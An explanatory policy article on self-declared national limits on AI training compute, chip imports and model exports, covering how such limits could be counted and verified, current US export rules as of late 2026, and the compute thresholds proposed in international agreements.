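# Self-Declared National Limits on AI Computing Power and Model Exports, and How They Are Monitored

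## What a self-declared limit is and what it could cover

Developers build the most capable AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips in large data centres. The chips are expensive, only a few companies can make them, and the data centres are easy to spot, so computing power is the part of AI development that governments can most easily measure. The United States already restricts who may buy the best chips, and researchers have drafted treaties that would cap their use. A country could also limit its own computing power, tell other countries what the limit is, and let them monitor whether it complies.

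A self-declared limit is a ceiling that a country chooses for itself and announces to others. The country would normally send it to a receiving body, meaning an international organisation or secretariat that collects the limits and, later, the reports on how each country kept them. Some older regimes work like this. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, a country can decide how many python skins it will export in a year and send the number to the convention's secretariat, which publishes it. As of late 2026, no country appears to have deposited a limit on AI computing power or model exports with an international body, so any account of how one would work relies on proposals and on inference from other fields.

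Negotiated caps and imposed controls can look similar to self-declared limits. A negotiated cap is a number that several states agree on. For example, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit anyone from using more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations to further train an existing model. An imposed control is a restriction that one state places on another. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the Commerce Department, issued a rule on data centres that rent out advanced American chips to Chinese companies. China had no part in choosing the rule's threshold. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round existing chip restrictions through third countries.

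Negotiated caps, imposed controls and self-declared limits differ in practice in who can change them. A country that wants to exceed a negotiated cap has to persuade the other parties, and a country under an imposed control has to persuade the state that imposed it. A government with a self-declared limit can declare a higher one by itself, which makes such limits easy to adopt but is also the main reason to doubt them.

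### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives 2×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2×10<sup>25</sup> for its GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold increase, and considers another ten-thousandfold increase possible by 2030. A country might set a ceiling by declaring that no developer on its territory will train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

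Limiting the number of operations is an indirect way to limit danger. Belfield defends this approach on the ground that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, so a government that wants to act earlier needs something it can measure beforehand. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes the same approach, on the ground that nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to ban dangerous development itself.

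The proxy becomes outdated quickly, though. Training compute for the leading systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, a ceiling set at the frontier would be a quarter of the frontier a year later. Developers can also get more out of the same compute, for instance by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one.

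FLOP counts operations, while FLOP/s measures how fast hardware performs them. Large training runs need many chips because a single chip would take far too long. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip usually used for comparison, reaches roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at best in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. One H100 would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Ten thousand would need just under four months at full speed, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers place them close together and connect them with very fast links.

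Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts. A home computer is irrelevant at this scale, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would exclude as much small equipment as possible to spare people who pose very little risk. Belfield acknowledges that the case for governing AI through compute would weaken if developers learned to spread large runs over many distant sites or needed far fewer operations for the same result.

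### Chip imports

A ceiling on chip imports counts hardware, not what people do with it. Counting individual chips would be misleading because a new chip may do the work of several old ones. Two units account for this difference. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is used in US export rules and multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores a little under 16,000. The January 2026 rule on sales to China (BIS, 2026) uses TPP to sort individual chips. Those below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, can qualify for case-by-case review, where applicants previously faced a presumption of refusal. TPP can also be added up across chips. The November 2026 rule on remote GPU access applies once a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under US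 arms embargoes (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The other unit, the H100-equivalent, counts a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same total computing speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. It is easier to picture and probably better suited to a public declaration, but the count depends on the type of arithmetic used to compare chip speeds.

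An import ceiling has two large gaps. First, it covers only what enters the country in a given period, not what the country makes itself. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build up its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A Chinese import ceiling would therefore be a poor guide to Chinese capacity. Second, the ceiling doesn't cover rented chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the chips. A country could stay well under its import ceiling while its developers trained their models abroad.

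The "compute cap" in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would close the first gap, because it limits the combined computing power of all the clusters an actor owns, wherever the chips came from. It would leave the rental gap open, because an actor that rents computing power doesn't own the clusters it uses.

### Frontier model exports

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. They are stored in a computer file, so a copy can leave the country without passing through a port. A country that limits exports would have to specify which of three different things the limit covers.

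Sending weights abroad comes closest to an ordinary export. A developer copies the file to a foreign customer or to a data centre in another country. Because the transfer has a sender and a recipient, a government can license and count it, but the exporting government has little control over the copy afterwards. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) formally introduced a US control of this kind for the weights of certain advanced "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed it.

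When a developer offers a model as a remote service, the weights stay in its home country. A foreign user types a request, the model runs on the developer's servers, and only the reply is sent abroad. Whether the provider has then exported anything is unsettled, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The question arose because on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to block foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the licence requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The department ended the measure on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic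 models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

That order was imposed on a single company, but a country that declared a ceiling on remote service would face the same problem, since a provider that cannot reliably tell foreign users from domestic ones has to cut off both. Unlike a transfer of weights, however, remote service is reversible, because the provider can stop it at any time.

Open publication means putting a model's weights online for anyone to download. A yearly quota makes little sense for this, because one publication reaches every country at once, there is no recipient to license, and the file can't be recalled. At most, a government could usefully declare which models it will allow developers to publish, such as only those trained with no more than a stated amount of compute.

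### One imaginary country through a full cycle

Suppose a country called Maravia makes no AI chips of its own and has two large data-centre operators and one developer of frontier models. Its industry ministry finds that the operators have 30,000 H100-equivalents installed and plan to import 20,000 more next year. The ministry sets an import ceiling of 25,000 H100-equivalents for the calendar year, a training ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP per model, and a maximum of two transfers of frontier model weights to foreign recipients. The import ceiling leaves headroom of 5,000. Headroom is the gap between a limit and what the country would have done without it. Maravia has therefore given up nothing on chips so far, and has only told its neighbours not to expect imports above 25,000.

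In October the ministry sends the three numbers to the receiving body. Each number needs a unit, a period and a rule for what to include. The rule should settle, for example, whether a chip that arrives in March and leaves in May counts toward the ceiling. Proposals for AI treaties rely on a similar step. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, most existing hardware comes under monitoring because countries declare it when they join.

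The declaration binds nobody inside Maravia until the ministry requires permission for imports, training runs and transfers. One operator applies to import 8,000 H100-equivalents and another applies to import 12,000. The ministry licenses both, which leaves 5,000 under the limit. In March the developer notifies the ministry that it plans to train a model on 10,000 H100s for 150 days. At 40% of the chips' top speed, the run would use about 5×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, half the ceiling, and the ministry approves it. (Belfield recommends that domestic law require such advance notice whether or not any international limit exists.) In June a foreign cloud company asks for a copy of the developer's best model, and supplying it uses one of the two transfers.

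The following April, Maravia reports that 19,000 H100-equivalents arrived, its developer carried out one large training run, and one set of weights left the country. By then, a chip that arrived in January of the limit year has been in use for fifteen months. This delay between an event and its appearance in a report is the reporting lag. The training figure comes from the developer itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the existing rules it examined, including those of the EU and the United States, also depend on companies' own reports and have no independent technical means of confirming the compute reported.

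Trading partners, however, keep their own records. Suppose the chip-exporting country logged 22,000 H100-equivalents shipped to Maravia. Comparing the exporter's record with the importer's, known as a mirror comparison, shows a gap of 3,000. Some chips may have been at sea on 31 December, or the two customs offices may count differently. There may also have been diversion, meaning that chips went to an unauthorised user or place. Even the higher figure is under the ceiling, so the gap is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a breach.

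Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using customs data to look for imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities could need. They note that a region could get round this by making chips locally or using older ones. Before accepting the weights, the receiving country can check that the transfer has a Maravian licence and fits within the declared limit of two.

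Then Maravia revises. Its operators want 40,000 H100-equivalents next year, so the ministry declares 45,000. Partners may object, but they have no vote.

### Why a government might declare a limit, and why it might refuse

The usual argument for limits is that they reassure rivals. Wasil and colleagues describe a race in which countries that fear falling behind skip the slow work of making AI safe. A public limit gives a rival something better than guesswork to plan with, provided the rival can detect cheating early and with some confidence. A government may also declare a limit in the hope, or on the condition, that others match it. Because the limit is self-declared, one country can start without waiting for a treaty, which could take a long time. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that even the executive who proposed that the AI industry pace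 its development of frontier models concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable. A unilateral declaration can take effect without agreed verification, but other countries then have less reason to believe it.

For a country that buys its chips abroad, keeping access to them may well be the stronger motive. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states with a certified system of AI oversight could import advanced chips. Nothing like it exists, but suppliers do connect chips with promises. When BIS cleared the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, it noted in the same announcement that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to invest in American data centres. That commitment did not limit the UAE's computing power, but a supplier more worried about misuse could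 ask for a declared ceiling instead of investment.

A government may also want a ceiling for domestic reasons, such as keeping the largest training runs within what its regulators can supervise or protecting its power grid. Belfield expects a data centre for the largest training run of 2030 to draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas* reports that data centres in the United States have already pushed up electricity prices and provoked local opposition. A government that already plans to slow construction loses little by declaring its limit to other countries.

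Competition discourages countries from declaring limits, and for the leading countries it is probably the deciding factor. "Whoever wins SI, wins," President Trump said in the same Gulf News report, using his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", its term for AI. Someone who believes this will see a limit low enough to constrain their country as a defeat and any higher limit as a waste of time. A mid-sized importer with no frontier developer has much less at stake, which suggests that the first declarations, if any, would come from countries whose restraint matters least.

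The need for secrecy makes declaring a limit difficult even for a government that favors the idea. An honest declaration shows rivals roughly how much hardware a country has and what AI models it could train, and the checks that would make the declaration believable reveal more. Wasil and colleagues expect on-site inspections in particular to raise objections about privacy and sovereignty.

The sovereignty objection can also apply to global AI rules as a whole. Trump opposed such rules at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, while President Xi Jinping called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A self-declared limit partly answers this objection because the country keeps control of its own number, but publishing that number gives other governments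 something to check and complain about. The two leaders did agree in Shenzhen, by Bessent's account, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That understanding includes no quantity that anyone could count and doesn't require either country to give up any chips.

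## What countries limit and report as of late 2026

No country appears to have notified an international body of a cap on its own training compute, chip imports or model exports. A government may have disclosed a limit to another government in confidence, but that would reassure only the recipient.

The few national restrictions on chips and models are mostly American. The table lists those that come closest to a self-declared limit.

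| Measure | What it limits | Who chose the limit | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chips per importing country; weights of the largest closed models | Imposed by the US on importers | Never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 |
| US rule on H200-class chips, January 2026 | Sales to China and Macau as a share of US sales | Imposed by the US on China | In force |
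| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Computing power that data centres rent to companies from China and other restricted countries | Imposed by the US on data centres and their customers | In force since 19 November |
| Chinese curbs on buying Nvidia chips | Purchases by Chinese companies | Chosen by China for itself, but not declared | Known from press reports |
| US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Foreign access to two models | Imposed by the US on an American company | Ended after 18 days |
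| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Military action without human involvement | Negotiated | Unwritten, with no quantity |

### Country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule was probably the closest thing to a set of national ceilings on AI chips, though the Biden administration set them rather than the importing countries. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule required licences worldwide for advanced chips but exempted 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. China and other sensitive destinations faced a presumption of refusal. For many of the remaining countries, BIS would normally approve licences until the country reached its cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

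A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Thirty buyers using their full allowance would together receive more computing power in one year than the cap allowed their country in three. Anyone drafting a national import ceiling would face the same problem, because small exemptions for individual buyers can add up to a very large amount for a country.

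The rule also limited where big companies could put their chips. An American or allied company could get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. In return, according to Mondaq, it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and it could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. Because these limits were percentages, the company could keep expanding abroad as long as it also expanded at home.

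Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) reports that the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. BIS would presume approval for the 18 allies and refusal for everyone else. The threshold is the same as Maravia's training ceiling, but it applied only to sending weights abroad, so an American developer could still train a model of any size.

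Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the Commerce Department would drop the rule. That announcement was only a press release, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The rule remained in place, unenforced, for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule formally rescinded the country caps and the control on weights.

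The caps therefore provide no evidence about whether national chip ceilings work, since BIS never had to count a country's imports against one. Their removal does show that imposed limits can be as easy to abandon as self-declared ones, because a new administration in Washington could remove all the caps at once, even though the importing countries could not raise their own.

### A ceiling on H200 sales that rises with American sales

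The January 2026 rule that opened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China also limits their volume. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter must show that the total TPP of a chip model sent to China and Macau is no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same model shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the model's first shipment to American customers to the date of the licence application.

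If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could obtain licences to send up to 500,000 to China. If shipments to American customers later reached 1.2 million, the ceiling would rise to 600,000. Because the count is cumulative, the ceiling never falls. Each chip model has a separate ceiling, so AMD's comparable MI325X has its own. The rule does not cap the total computing power that China may import.

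The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the rule's conditions are meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A ratio suits that purpose because China's absolute level matters less than the American lead. A country that declared a limit to slow down a race would need a different kind of limit, because a ceiling tied to a rival's purchases rises whenever the rival buys more.

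BIS relies heavily on exporters' own figures, although it has said it will routinely confirm relevant parts of what they certify. The exporter reports its own American sales and arranges for an independent laboratory in the United States to test each shipment. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale and can test a sample it chooses. It checks that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states, but does not check the 50% ratio.

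The rule also covers how chips are used after delivery, including some transfers of models trained on them. An exporter must list the remote users it expects from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer model weights trained on those chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

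The ceiling has probably restrained very little so far, because Chinese companies seem to want fewer chips than it allows. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200s, which suggests that Chinese purchases are well below half of American ones. He also called the H200 the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times.

### China's curbs on its own purchases

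The shortage of Chinese orders may be partly the Chinese government's choice. According to press reports, China's internet regulator told large technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Of the measures in the table, this comes closest to a country limiting its own chip imports.

China's policy still falls well short of a self-declared limit. The reports described an instruction to companies, with no annual national total and no notice to other governments. Foreign officials have to work out the policy from leaks and Nvidia's order book, and Beijing can reverse it without explanation.

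The motive also seems different. If Beijing is replacing foreign chips with domestic ones, as Bessent's account suggests, other countries would be wrong to read a fall in imports as restraint.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad instead of buying them. Above a threshold of 12 million TPP, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre. BIS reviews applications case by case, so a data centre can lawfully exceed the threshold if BIS approves.

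News reports give very different chip counts for the threshold. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750 H100s or H200s. Both counts can be right because they may refer to different chips. A count of 330 implies about 36,000 TPP per chip, which is more than twice an H100's score and fits Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

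The threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. A company that rented 760 H100s for 150 days and ran them at 40% of their top speed could perform about 4×10<sup>24</sup> operations, a fifth of GPT-4's training compute.

The rule adds up computing power across linked data centres to stop operators from staying under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between several buildings. Linked data centres include sites with digital connections that share resources or balance workloads as a unified whole, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. That would help it run finished models but would be much less useful for one large training run, in which the chips have to exchange results constantly.

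Holland & Knight report that the rule also applies when a data centre serves a customer from an unrestricted country that is training models for a Chinese company. Suppliers are expected to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know about a restricted use, which gives data centres that want American chips a strong reason to answer.

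The rule can also cover chips that are already abroad. According to the National Law Review (2026), a data centre that later starts to provide restricted access needs authorisation even if the original shipment was legal. Data centres that provided such access before the rule was published have 90 days from 19 November, or until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Some of the rule's boundaries remain unclear. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, but Katten points out that the preamble seems to give operators of these systems only 90 days before they need a licence. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has also not explained which factors it will consider in its case-by-case reviews, or what happens to a data centre that has applied for a licence but not received one when the 90 days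 end.

### New licence destinations and monthly reports

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the buyer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Legal 500 counts about 45 countries with such a requirement. Terms are easier for the United Arab Emirates, where BIS presumes approval for most shipments and requires no licence when the recipient and all end users are on a list of approved companies.

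In the five new destinations, American companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports with BIS. Each report must list the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies, any additional end users, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. According to the National Law Review, reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so BIS should learn about a shipment within about a month. Other countries had to wait up to fifteen months in the imaginary case of Maravia.

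These reports contain nearly everything a national import declaration would need. A government could use the quantities and TPP to calculate how much computing power had arrived. But the reports cover only exempt shipments to American companies in five countries, and they go to BIS. An importing country that wanted to declare its own ceiling would have to collect its own figures or ask the US government for them. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, which could provide some of that information.

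China objected to the November rule at once. Its Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said the measures violated understandings between the two countries, VOA reported. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A limit imposed by another country gives a government reason to evade it and to retaliate. A government would have less reason to resent a limit it chose itself, though it could still be tempted to evade it.

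### The June 2026 order on two Claude models

The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days in June 2026 is the closest example of a country restricting exports of its own frontier models. The government imposed the order on a company, but to other countries it resembled a national decision to bar unlicensed exports of a product. The government did not set a quota or offer the restriction as a commitment to other governments, and it ended the restriction when it chose.

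The withdrawal was also unusually easy to observe. When a developer shuts down a remote service, any former user abroad can notice by trying to log in. A declared ban on foreign access to a model would therefore be much easier for foreigners to verify than a limit that allowed some access, such as a maximum number of foreign users, which only the provider could count.

The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights is gone. The January rule still restricts some transfers, but only of weights trained on the chips it covers. Neither that rule nor the June order sets a yearly limit on the number of models or transfers, so a country that wanted to declare such a limit would have to design its own method of counting.

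### Where a country could send a declaration

The United States and China have a channel that could carry declarations between them, although they created it for other purposes. After President Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate line of communication for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what the two governments would have to tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

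A declared ceiling would be simpler to send through such a channel than a warning about an incident, because the government would choose the number in advance and would not have to decide during a crisis whether an event was serious enough to mention. Many of the leading AI developers are in these two countries, so even a private exchange of ceilings could be useful. But other countries would not see the numbers or any later reports unless the two governments published them.

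Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first exchange of the US-China AI dialogue in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. According to the same report, the two governments had scheduled the next round for 27 November and agreed to use it to work out further details of their cooperation on AI governance.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, between those two dates. They reached an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The public learned about it from Bessent's television interview. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)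 reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure AI "always remains under human control". The governments would have to write down much more before anyone could monitor a limit between them.

Countries that don't want to depend on Washington and Beijing have other possible venues for declaring limits. One is the World AI Cooperation Organisation of July 2026, which China proposed the year before. It could collect declarations from many countries and publish them side by side, but governments that distrust China may hesitate to send it details of their computing power. Another possible starting point is the joint call on AI that 22 countries and the European Commission made in September 2026. Having already acted together, these governments may be more willing to exchange limits, though they would still have to agree on who collects them.

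### The American objection to global governance

The United States, which has the most to declare, is also the strongest opponent of an international system. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supports talking to China about AI but has warned, as Stan reports, that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He also rejects what he calls a globalist scheme of control. The United States has asked the G20, the group of major economies, not to govern AI. In its "Carolina Principles", the G20 also opposes new regulatory bodies for AI.

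Part of the argument is that rules could forfeit AI's benefits. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and promised to block rules that would destroy its potential, according to VOA. Anyone who thinks AI will bring large gains in medicine or productivity has to count every delay as a loss. International rules may also be harder to correct than national ones, since a government can fix a mistake in its own law without other countries' agreement.

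Self-declared limits avoid much of this objection because the body receiving them needs no authority to approve or refuse a country's limit. They also do not strictly require a new institution, since an existing organisation could publish the declarations.

Kratsios's worry that a voluntary system could drift into a binding one is harder to answer. Once governments file numbers every year, other countries can compare them, criticise the high ones and propose a common maximum. Some supporters would want the system to become binding. A government that opposes binding limits might therefore refuse to file any limit, even a generous one. Supporters could offer a fixed end date or a written right to withdraw, but a country with a large lead in computing power may still see little reason to take the risk.

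American politicians don't all share this position, and Trump's statements have varied. After meeting Xi, he said both leaders want regulations for AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, which cites Fox News. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, which would restrict American developers far more than a self-declared ceiling with generous headroom.

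## Turning a cap into something that can be counted

A government that declares a cap on AI has to say what it will count. It could count the operations in each training run, all the AI operations in the country in a year, the speed of the installed chips, the chips imported each year, or the models its developers offer abroad and the users they serve there. Operations and chips are easy to convert into each other, but each kind of cap relies on records held by different people, and each leaves something uncounted.

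### From chips to operations

The number of operations in a training run depends on how many chips it uses, how fast they work and for how long:

Training compute (FLOP) = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

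An H100 with a top speed of about 9.9×10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation, performs about 3.1×10<sup>21</sup> operations in 90 days. A 90-day run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would need about 325,000 H100s, and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need about 325. The larger run would need 650,000 chips at 20% utilisation and about 217,000 at 60%. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the length of a run, but not the utilisation, can only estimate its training compute to within a threefold range.

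The formula also works for the TPP figures in American export rules. The roughly 760 H100s at the threshold of the November 2026 rule on remote access could perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year at 40% utilisation. Switching them to 8-bit arithmetic would make them about twice as fast but leave their TPP unchanged, because TPP multiplies speed by the bit length of the numbers. A country under a TPP ceiling could therefore roughly double its yearly FLOP without adding chips.

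A national total starts from the number of chips in the country:

National chip stock = last year's stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

Maravia, the imaginary country, began its limit year with 30,000 H100-equivalents and reported imports of 19,000. If it exported none and retired 2,000, it ended the year with 47,000. Those chips could perform almost 6×10<sup>26</sup> operations a year at 40% utilisation, enough for nearly six training runs at Maravia's ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The exporting country logged 3,000 more chips than Maravia reported. If those chips arrived, they could add nearly 4×10<sup>25</sup> operations a year, and the undercount would carry into later years because each year's count starts from the previous year's stock.

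A country's actual stock of chips is harder to establish. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Even a complete list of owners would not give national totals, because an American company may keep many of its chips in Malaysia.

### What each kind of cap covers

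| What the cap counts | Who holds the data | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | The developer and, in part, its cloud provider | The number of runs, and computation after training |
| Total national FLOP per year | Each data-centre operator, for its own chips | The purpose of the computation, and chips rented abroad |
| Installed FLOP/s or TPP | Data-centre owners and chip sellers | How long the chips run and for what, and chips rented abroad |
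| Chips imported per year | Importers, exporters and customs offices on both sides | Domestic production, chips already in the country, and chips rented abroad |
| Models or users served abroad | The company that provides the model | How capable the models are, and how much each user does with them |

A cap on each training run most directly addresses the usual worry, that someone will build a much more capable model. The developer has the best records of a run. Cloud providers log chip-hours, chip types and power draw for billing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but each provider has records only for its own customers, and no outside party has them for a developer that owns its data centres. A per-run cap also permits any number of runs just below the limit.

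A cap on total national FLOP would close that gap, but it would count a hospital's image analysis the same way as frontier training. It would also be the hardest to count, since every operator would have to report how busy its chips were. H100s already contain counters that record operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them weak evidence against a dishonest operator, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them. It cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

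Installed capacity is easier to count than actual use because an idle chip counts as much as a busy one. The government needs a list of chips and their specifications, but no log of what they ran. However, such a cap limits how much computing a country could do, which may be much more than it actually does.

Mirror comparison makes chip imports relatively easy to check, but a fixed cap on yearly imports lets the stock grow. If Maravia imported 25,000 H100-equivalents every year and retired 2,000, its stock would rise from 30,000 to 145,000 in five years. A government that wants to hold its capacity steady has to cap the stock itself.

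Caps on foreign users have the least reliable unit, because one user may be a student who asks a question a week and another may be a company that resells the model to a million customers. Counting the text the model produces for foreign customers would measure use better.

A country that wants others to believe its limit would probably do best to cap both the size of each training run and its total installed capacity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a similar combination. It prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so clusters small enough to escape monitoring are too slow for a prohibited run. They are more of a concern for further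 training of existing models, which the draft treaty limits to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, because sixteen H100s could reach that limit in about six months.

### Thresholds in published proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in four proposals for international limits. One is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. The table adds the number of H100s that a 90-day run at the prohibited level would need at 40% utilisation.

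| Proposal | Prohibited above | Monitored or licensed above | H100s for a 90-day run at the prohibited level | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None given | 3,250 | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of existing models | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 325 | Monitored above 16 H100-equivalents |
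| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 325,000 | Prohibited above 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, licensed above 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 325,000 | Prohibited above 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, licensed above 10<sup>18</sup> |

The prohibited levels differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues set theirs low because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they consider setting the threshold too high far worse than setting it too low. Their limit is below the training compute of models that were already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A country that declared it would therefore be ruling out training runs of a size that others had already completed. A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> would leave its developers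 much more room.

Miotti and Aguirre propose the same limit on total operations, but their speed limits differ greatly. If the speed limits apply to a cluster's peak speed, the largest cluster allowed under Miotti's proposal would have about 10,000 H100s and would need almost eight years to perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations at 40% utilisation. Aguirre's proposal would allow a cluster ten times larger, which would need less than ten months. Miotti's speed limit would therefore stop a developer long before the limit on total operations did.

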